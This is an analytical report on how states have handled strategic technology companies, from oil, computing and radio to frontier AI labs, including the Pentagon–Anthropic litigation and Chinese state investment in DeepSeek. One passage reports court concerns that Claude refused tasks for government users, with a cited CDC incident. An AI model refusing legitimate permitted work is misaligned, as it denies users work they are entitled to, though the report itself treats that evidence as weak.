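The countries diverged once civilian nuclear power became practical. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government remained the sole owner of fissile material until 1964. In Britain and France, state-owned electricity companies bought and ran the commercial reactors. Each country largely gave its reactors to whoever already ran its power stations. Britain and France had nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s, while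 private companies supplied most American electricity. The United States' lead in nuclear technology therefore may not explain why it opened reactors to private firms.

### Computers

By the 1960s IBM dominated the world computer market. The American government had helped it get there mainly as a customer, and took no shares in the company. In the 1950s IBM built the computers for SAGE, an air-defence system that tracked aircraft by combining radar reports from across North America, and the work brought in roughly half a billion dollars. IBM also built machines for the nuclear weapons laboratories.

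Britain and France relied much more on industrial policy. In 1968 the British government encouraged a merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL), to give the country one company large enough to compete with IBM. The government provided £13.5 million in grants and paid £3.5 million for a 10.5% stake. It also gave ICL preference when buying large computers.

France started its Plan Calcul in 1966, partly because Washington had refused to license the export of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. Another reason was that General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. Under the plan, the French government arranged a merger of smaller manufacturers into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique. Private industrial groups owned the company, and the state supported it with subsidies and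 public orders.

The leader and the followers made different arrangements in computing. In January 1969, months after Britain had merged its computer manufacturers to make them bigger, the American Justice Department sued IBM for monopolizing the market, and it didn't drop the case until 1982. The American government could treat its champion as a threat to competition because it had other domestic suppliers, whereas Britain worried that it would soon have none.

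Whether a country led or followed explains this difference better than whether the technology was military. Computers were essential to American air defence and weapons design, yet the government never tried to own IBM. It got the machines through contracts and used export licences to keep some of them from France. Of the five dimensions, it had purchasing and some decision rights, but not ownership. The export controls are the closest of these historical parallels to the temporary restriction on Fable 5, although they blocked a sale to a foreign government rather than a public release.

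### Radio

The United States was a follower in radio. The British-owned Marconi company dominated long-distance wireless before the First World War and controlled the largest American operator through a subsidiary. The US Navy took over most private stations when the country entered the war in 1917. After the war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make naval control permanent, but Congress refused.

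The navy then helped to create a private champion. In 1919 naval officers persuaded General Electric to call off a planned sale to Marconi of its Alexanderson alternator, the best long-distance transmitter of the time. That October General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American subsidiary. RCA's rules limited foreign shareholders to 20% of the votes. The government owned no shares, but the rules allowed its representative to attend board meetings without a vote.

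Germany had reacted to Marconi in a similar way. In 1903 the Kaiser pressed two rival electrical companies, Siemens and AEG, to combine their radio work in a new firm, Telefunken. Like these followers, Britain, the leader, left its main developer privately owned. But the British Post Office licensed radio operators and in 1909 bought Marconi's coastal stations, which communicated with ships. The British government therefore owned more of the network than the American government did after it returned the stations it had taken over during the war.

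The followers created champions because they feared depending on Marconi, and radio's usefulness to navies made that fear much stronger. But if radio's military use had been decisive, Daniels would probably have got the naval monopoly he wanted. The United States' position as a follower can't explain why he didn't, since other followers put their governments in charge of important industries. Congress's hostility to public ownership is the more obvious reason.

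Radio is also useful because the American government was a follower there. It organized a champion, RCA, in 1919, then sued one fifty years later, when it was the leader in computers. Its treatment of RCA had begun to change by 1930, when the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the company and its main shareholders. By then, foreign control of American radio was no longer a serious worry. Different administrations and economic conditions could also explain the change, so the sequence is only suggestive.

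### The four technologies compared

| Technology | Leader | Followers' arrangements | Leader's arrangement | Did they match? | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | United States | Britain bought 51% of a company; France backed one and later bought 35% | Private companies, after a failed attempt to buy shares | No, though the leader tried | Frontier position, through the companies' wealth |
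| Nuclear energy | United States | State bodies | State monopoly until 1954, then licensed private reactors | Yes, until 1954 | Military character |
| Computers | United States | Mergers and subsidies, with a 10.5% stake in Britain | Contracts, export controls and an antitrust suit | No | Frontier position |
| Radio | Britain | Private champions with state backing | Private developer; the state owned coastal stations | Partly | Frontier position, for the choice to back a champion |

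We can't estimate how often leaders copy followers from these four technologies. They are famous cases picked by hand, and aircraft, satellites or semiconductors might have given different answers. Only one of the four matches under a strict definition, but a looser one could also count radio and the 1943 attempt, making three. Even if the four were a random sample, one match would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of under 1% to about 81%.

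For a match to count as a successful prediction, the followers must also have acted first. In nuclear energy, the American government was running the Manhattan Project before France created its commissariat, so an observer could have used the American arrangement to predict the French one but not the reverse. IBM's military contracts likewise came before ICL and the Plan Calcul. Oil is the only case in which the followers settled on an arrangement well before the leader tried it, and the leader's attempt failed.

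American reluctance to own companies seems to matter as much as frontier position. Washington didn't become a shareholder in RCA, where the United States was behind, or in Casoc and IBM, where it was ahead. This reluctance may have weakened by 2025, when the government took its stake in Intel. Any forecast based on it depends on whether that purchase was an exception or a lasting change.

### Whether governments copied one another

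Ickes's wish to match Britain suggests that governments may adopt an arrangement partly because others have. The best evidence on this comes from oil, mostly from countries that took over foreign companies. Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argues that governments in oil-producing countries were unsure how much power they had over the companies and learned from one another's attempts. After Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938 and Iran in 1951, the companies isolated both countries from international markets, which discouraged other governments. The North African nationalizations of 1971 showed that such sanctions no longer worked, and more governments followed.

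Kobrin found that the data were consistent with this account. But a wave of nationalizations could also have a common cause, such as a jump in oil prices that gave every producer the same incentive. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, addresses part of this problem with a statistical model of 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005. The model controls for oil prices, political institutions, production history and several other factors.

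Nationalization was still more likely in the year after other countries had nationalized. The effect was stronger among countries in the same region and mostly disappeared after two years. The predicted chance that a country would nationalize in a given year also rose with the oil price, from about 1% at the average price to about 4% at three standard deviations above it. Mahdavi doesn't claim to have proved that copying caused the waves, since the model can't rule out every shared influence. The study also defines nationalization broadly, as the creation of a majority state-owned oil company, so it includes cases without any seizure.

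The United States didn't join the wave of oil nationalizations. The model's estimated chance of an American nationalization peaked at 10% in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and Mahdavi lists the country among those the model predicts poorly. That judgment may be too harsh, because something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Canada went through the same price shock and founded a national oil company, Petro-Canada, in 1975. That year the US Congress authorized the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government-owned stock of oil for emergencies. This gave Washington much of what Hull had wanted from his 1943 contract, without having to take a stake in an oil company.

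American restraint isn't strong evidence against Kobrin's theory. The governments he studied were deciding whether they could defy foreign companies without losing their markets. Washington was dealing mainly with its own companies and had little reason to fear such retaliation. His theory is therefore more useful for predicting how middle powers will learn from one another's disputes with American AI companies than how Washington will treat those companies.

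Galton's objection about copied customs applies here too. The Mexican and Iranian experiences discouraged other governments from nationalizing, so their decisions to leave the companies alone in the following years weren't independent. The same could happen in AI if one middle power tried to take over a foreign company's data centres and lost access to its models.

A government's successful takeover of AI assets would probably be harder for other governments to copy than a successful takeover of oil assets. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares countries that buy "sovereign AI" with the Middle Eastern states that granted oil concessions, but notes that the oil companies came to obtain a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. A government that seized an oil field still had the oil, but seizing a data centre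 wouldn't secure the next model.

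## How the United States has treated its frontier labs

During the Cold War, the US government used contracts and export licences to get what it wanted from IBM. In 2025 and 2026 it used the same two tools much more aggressively on frontier AI labs, while buying shares in chipmakers and rare-earth miners. If middle powers' arrangements predict American policy, we would expect the government to buy from its labs, subsidize them or partner with them. Sceptics would expect it to give the labs orders, because they are subject to American law.

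### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, and sets out the facts that neither side disputes.

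In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because it believed AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, which were purely contractual.

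On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

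Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The government had never before publicly applied this designation to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

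The government and Anthropic kept talking. On 2 March Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Two days later he emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close". In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the designation under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

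| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, adding a malicious function, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, adding a malicious function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Reach | Pentagon contracts for national security systems | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for it; could widen to civilian agencies after a review |
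| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The courts disagreed from the start. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

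On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written rationale was Michael's four-page memo, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. The Pentagon had also stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered.

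The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the broader law differently and held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they reasoned that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motives. Restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. On free speech, Stanciuc's (2026) *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

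The evidence about those refusals is weaker than it sounds. Lin's order describes one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one. Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the majority was partly worried about future models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to send updates. Lin found that Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon has installed, but the company does decide how to train the replacement. The Pentagon's main protection is testing each new model before approving it, and its memo did not explain why that would be inadequate.

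Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let the secretary treat any contractor who rejected his terms as a national security threat. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

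Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and arguably to keep it out of contractors' weapons systems. It doesn't justify Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence, and Lin found that section 3252 did not authorize that ban.

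On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026), and the court has not announced a decision. Such requests rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

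In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. MeriTalk reported that Lin also ruled against orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other providers, including OpenAI and Google.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two uses recorded in Lin's order.

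The dispute gives the sceptics only partial support. Washington used powers over a domestic lab that no middle power has over a foreign one, but it wanted Claude without the two limits and didn't get it. Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel Anthropic, so the dispute didn't test whether the government can make an unwilling lab supply a model on its terms. Instead, the Pentagon changed suppliers, as a dissatisfied customer would, and tried to make its contractors do the same.

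### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

The government had more success in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic did this to comply with an "export control directive", according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Published accounts don't name the statute behind the directive, but it is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can tell a company that a particular product needs an export licence.

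If so, the legal basis was fairly weak. American export rules mainly cover goods, software and technical information that change hands. A customer who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but not the model, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Judges might have settled the question if Anthropic had sued, but the restriction ended through negotiation. On 30 June Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls, after the company took steps to address officials' safety concerns.

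The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, a source told CNN (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). This was a request, and Ziady mentions no law that would have let officials require it.

These episodes are better evidence for the sceptics than the Pentagon dispute is. The government owned no shares in either lab, yet it kept Anthropic's models from customers and influenced who would get OpenAI's. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court, but it obeyed the export directive and negotiated. One likely reason is that refusing a customer loses revenue, while knowingly breaking export rules is a crime. Washington therefore seems to have more power to stop a release than to decide what a lab must allow its customers to do, although two episodes are limited evidence.

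### Voluntary arrangements

The government also has voluntary arrangements with the labs. Like testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, the 30-day review created in June 2026 gives the government access but no right to stop a release. But the US government could follow a review with an export directive, so labs have more reason than in Britain to take part and address officials' concerns.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and is a White House partner on AI safety even though the Pentagon calls it a security risk.

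On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

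Officials have said the Force will leave risk management mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force is chartered to find ways to improve the government's response to hacks and other incidents under existing authorities. It may continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to a permanent agency. Michael is one of its three vice chairs, and Hegseth is a member.

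The charter relies on existing authorities, so the Force isn't designed to give Washington a clear legal power over releases. Officials who wanted to stop a release in 2027 would probably have to adapt export or procurement law again. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", which is a reason for the government not to slow its own labs much.

### Where Washington has taken shares

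The US government has taken stakes in other technology companies more readily than in frontier labs. The best-known is its passive stake in Intel. Trump said in May 2026 that he should have asked for more, according to Avcioglu.

The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials looks more like a middle power's support for a champion. MP owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and rare earths go into the magnets used in motors, missiles and drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares, which, together with warrants, could give it about 15% of the company. It also guaranteed a minimum price for MP's main product for ten years and promised to ensure buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory.

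Washington put no money into U.S. Steel. It obtained a golden share in the company in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it for nearly $15 billion. The share lets the president veto certain plant closures, a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, and transfers of production or jobs abroad.

Nobody has agreed to a comparable deal for a frontier lab. OpenAI proposes a public fund that would hold 5% of each leading AI company's shares. It would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. Ziady describes the discussions as early, and it is unclear whether the other companies would join.

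Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50% stake would need an act of Congress, and none has passed. The sums involved are growing. Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to the CNBC interview with Michael, so a 5% stake would be worth nearly $100 billion and a 50% stake nearly $1 trillion.

| Company | Arrangement | What the government gave | Status in late November 2026 |
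|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% passive stake | $8.9bn, largely grants already awarded | Completed in 2025 |
| MP Materials | Preferred shares and warrants, up to about 15% | $400m, a price guarantee and assured sales | Agreed in 2025 |
| U.S. Steel | Golden share with vetoes | Approval of a foreign takeover | In force since 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5%, through a public fund | Nothing, as proposed | No agreement announced |
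| Leading AI companies (Sanders) | 50% of each | Would need legislation | Not enacted |

### Does Washington buy in where America lags?

The completed deals suggest that Washington may buy shares in American companies in industries where they lag, and give them orders in industries where they lead. A government that can't get enough advanced chips or magnets at home has to pay somebody to make them. Washington already has several strong suppliers of frontier AI, so its problem is how to control them. If this is right, the sceptics' explanation of middle powers also applies within the United States, because Washington behaves like a middle power in industries where American companies lag.

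Comparing companies within one country has a big advantage over comparing the United States with Saudi Arabia or India. Intel and Anthropic have the same president, Congress, courts and constitution, so none of these can explain why the government treated them differently.

| Industry | American position | Government's main measure | Fit with the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip manufacturing (Intel) | Behind Taiwan | Bought a stake | Yes |
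| Rare earths (MP Materials) | Far behind China | Bought shares and guaranteed prices | Yes |
| Steel (U.S. Steel) | Far behind China | Took a golden share without paying | Partly |
| AI chip design (Nvidia) | Ahead | Restricted exports | Yes, so far |
| Quantum computing (IBM and others) | Among the leaders | Took stakes | No |
| Frontier AI (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Ahead | Restricted releases and purchases | Yes, apart from OpenAI's offer |

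Steel fits the conjecture only partly. The industry is behind, but Washington obtained a right to give orders, which under the conjecture should happen only where America leads. Quantum computing is a clearer exception because, according to Avcioglu, the government has taken stakes in IBM and in quantum companies, although American companies are among the world's leaders in that field.

Even without these exceptions, six industries are a very small sample. If the golden share counts as a stake, the government took stakes in four of the six, including all three where America lags. Had it picked four at random, it would have had a one in five chance of including those three. The six are also well-known cases rather than a random sample. A proper test would classify all 41 companies in the Cato Institute's count, along with similar companies in which the government took no stake.

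OpenAI's offer is the most important exception to the conjecture, because it concerns a frontier lab. America leads in frontier AI, and investors have given OpenAI all the capital it needs, so Washington has no shortage to fix by becoming a shareholder. Trump has called public ownership stakes in the AI giants "a beautiful thing", so the interest isn't only on OpenAI's side. That makes the exception harder to dismiss on the grounds that OpenAI made the offer and the government would receive shares, not buy them.

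The conjecture fails here because it assumes that a government takes shares to secure supplies. OpenAI describes its plan as a way to share AI's profits with the public. Alaska's fund has the same purpose, and Alaska set it up because it had a lot of oil. A government that wants a share of the profits will look first at its most successful companies, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

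Intel's financial weakness may explain its case better than America's position in chipmaking does. Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and had good reason to accept the government's terms, whereas the frontier labs could raise money from private investors. The same difference in need for government money helps explain why Britain got shares in Anglo-Persian while the United States failed to get them in Casoc. But financial weakness doesn't explain the golden share in U.S. Steel, which made a profit in 2024 and had a foreign buyer ready to pay for it.

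A broader explanation is that Washington gets shares or special rights when a company needs something from it. Intel needed money, and U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel needed approval for their merger. OpenAI may want political goodwill, since it made its offer public only in 2026, when officials were holding up releases. However, according to Avcioglu, CNBC reported that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, so those restrictions can't have been his original reason. The broader explanation is also hard to disprove, because almost every large company needs something from the government.

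The kind of danger could also matter. Officials fear a shortage of chips and magnets, and buying shares or guaranteeing prices helps to increase production. With frontier models they fear misuse, such as cyberattacks, which owning shares does nothing to prevent. In these cases, the industries where officials fear a shortage are mostly the ones where America lags, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

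Nvidia could help distinguish between some of these explanations. It is far ahead of its rivals and extremely profitable, and the government is considering whether to buy a stake in it. A purchase would count against both the conjecture and the explanation based on financial weakness. It would fit a wish to share in the profits, or a bargain over export licences. Nvidia already made one such bargain in August 2025, when it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences.

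### The United States on the five dimensions

The American record can now go beside the middle-power cases.

| Dimension | United States and its frontier labs | Closest middle-power case |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No announced stake; 5% under discussion | India's expected 1–2% of Sarvam |
| Funding | Almost entirely private | Britain's agreements, which involve no funding |
| Purchasing | Pentagon agreements worth up to $200m per lab | French armed forces' agreement with Mistral |
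| Access | Voluntary review before release; Pentagon tests the models it buys | Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Decision rights | Export restriction on Anthropic's models; request to limit GPT-5.6 | European Commission's powers under the AI Act |

On the first four dimensions, the middle-power cases include something roughly like the American arrangement. This is weak evidence that they predict American policy, because they would also have matched full state ownership or large public subsidies, which Washington didn't choose.

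The middle-power cases are least useful for predicting decision rights. The Commission may restrict or withdraw a model under a published law, and the provider can contest the decision in court. The US government restricted Anthropic's models without publishing clear grounds, then lifted the restriction after private talks. Both governments can keep a model off the market, but the two systems are very different for a lab trying to predict what officials will do.

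Four American measures have no counterpart in any of the nine cases:

- an export-control order that made a domestic lab disable its own models;
- a request that a lab release a model only to customers the government had approved;
- a designation that kept a domestic lab's products out of other companies' defence work;
- a threat to compel a lab to supply its model without usage limits.

As the sceptics would expect, the export order and the request for approved customers make most sense for frontier models. A middle power would gain little by restricting its champion's model if foreign companies sold better ones.

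Neither the designation nor the threat of compulsion depends on a lab being at the frontier. India could bar its defence contractors from using Sarvam's models, and France could try to force Mistral to accept military uses it disliked. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the American fight could not have happened in the same way in Europe, but a European defence ministry could still drop a supplier and tell its contractors to do the same.

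The number of suppliers may explain the difference better than law or frontier position does. The Pentagon could do without Claude because OpenAI and Google were ready to replace it, whereas India or France would lose its strongest domestic developer by cutting off Sarvam or Mistral. South Korea, which has several developers, was the middle power most willing to drop one. So if one American lab moved far ahead of the others, Washington would find it harder to punish that lab by taking its business elsewhere.

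## How China has treated its frontier labs

China is the harder case for both sides of the argument. Its best labs are close behind the American ones, and its government has more legal power over them than Washington has over OpenAI or Anthropic. Sceptics would therefore expect Beijing to give its labs orders and have little need to buy shares in them. But American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so it shares one of the middle powers' constraints. When Chinese state investors buy shares in a lab, people who think middle powers' arrangements predict China's can count the purchase as support, while sceptics can reply that China was acting as a follower.

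The gap between Chinese and American models is fairly small. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that V4-Pro, from the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026). DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to 陳, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*.

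The chip shortage is more serious. Over four months in 2026, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million ($2.8 million), more than five times the price in most other countries. These figures come from 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan that autumn, which would buy servers with about 44,000 of these chips in China, or more than 220,000 in most other countries.

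Chinese chipmakers fill part of the gap. They have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, 陳 reports, and DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to V4. DeepSeek and Huawei have since worked together on programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). But Chinese buyers pay five times the usual price for Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Huawei's are not as good.

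### Steering without seizure

In June 2026 The Cairo Review argued that Beijing has so many ways to influence a lab that it has little need to own one. The journal calls this "state steering".

Model registration is the most formal of these instruments. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, and no American agency has a comparable standing power. But the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and the assessment focuses on a model's output, especially about politics, so it is a poor test of whether a model is dangerously good at hacking.

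Officials who allocate computing power can favour cooperative labs, and this matters more when chips are scarce. China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, and a national system to monitor and distribute it. Beijing has at times made the shortage worse. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

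The Chinese state buys AI mainly through state-owned companies. The agency that oversees the largest of them is pushing them to invest in computing and to support AI across industry. Military purchasing seems to play a smaller part than in the United States. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, so Beijing has had less reason for a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

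Party channels are the hardest to observe. Communist Party rules call for a Party branch in any company with at least three full Party members, and officials can give guidance without citing a law. Outsiders rarely learn of this guidance, so when a lab does what Beijing wants, they can't easily tell whether it agrees or was told to.

The Cairo Review argues that seizing a lab could drive away its best researchers, slow development, and lead managers to work for their superiors in the bureaucracy instead of their customers. The lab could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Chinese labs also rely on open research and on developers abroad. Officials seem to recognize this, since they have promised better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy.

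The risk of losing researchers is real, because DeepSeek has lost several without any takeover. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (ciw.news) reports that Luo Fuli, who helped build DeepSeek's V3 model, went to Xiaomi, and that others went to ByteDance and Tencent, but all three companies are Chinese. If a takeover only moved researchers between Chinese labs, Beijing would lose much less than if they went abroad, so the argument depends partly on where they would go.

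The steering argument is also hard to disprove. If officials rarely intervene in public, that could mean either that steering works so well they don't need to or that they have less influence than their powers suggest. The Cairo Review relies heavily on official plans and slogans, which are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what labs do. A documented case of a lab changing or delaying a model on official instructions would be stronger evidence for steering, while a lab openly ignoring such instructions without consequences would be evidence against it.

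### Who paid for DeepSeek

Investment is easier to follow than guidance, and DeepSeek is the most revealing case because it had no outside investors until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In April 2026, before letting outside investors in, he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. That stake and a partnership he controlled gave him all the voting rights, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

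| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51bn yuan ($7.4bn) | 105.5bn yuan ($15.8bn) |
| Value of the company afterwards | 351–400bn yuan | About 615.5bn yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang 20bn, Tencent 10bn, the battery maker CATL 5bn | Tencent 10bn, CATL and its chairman 10bn, China Mobile and Citic Securities about 8bn each |
| National AI fund | 1bn yuan | 1bn yuan |
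| State investors' share of the money | About 2% | About 27% |
| Outside investors with votes | The national AI fund | The national AI fund; most others have none |

The national AI fund, set up in early 2025, is the central government's most direct link to DeepSeek. It had planned a much larger investment in the first round and at one point expected to lead it, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang instead became the largest investor, putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership he manages, give up their votes and keep their holdings for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

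DeepSeek sought 50 billion yuan in its second round and raised about 100 billion, a total Reuters confirmed in October. The Reuters report, which The Standard carried as *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, said many of the investors had state backing but gave no percentage.

The figures of 2% and 27% come from The Information, as reported by 凤凰网 and other Chinese outlets. DeepSeek hasn't published its own figures, but both can be roughly checked. In the first round, the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan was 2% of the 51 billion total. In the second, registration records list China Mobile and Citic Securities, both state-controlled, as contributing about 7.7% each, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Their contributions make up more than half of the 27%. The rest could plausibly have come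 from China Telecom, China Life and the investment bank CICC, which each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

### A share of the round and a share of the company

Chinese state investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, but their total financial interest in the company is just under 5%. They contributed about 28.5 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, and the whole company was worth about 615.5 billion afterwards, so their money bought about 4.6% of it. The national AI fund's investment in the first round bought about 0.3%, which the second round diluted slightly.

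That may be an underestimate. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Some of the private funds that invested in DeepSeek may therefore be investing public money too.

State investors have an even smaller share of the votes. The second-round investors hold their stake through a partnership that owns about 17.3% of DeepSeek. A company 99% owned by Liang runs the partnership, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. China Mobile's 8 billion yuan bought it a share of any profits, but Liang controls the partnership's votes.

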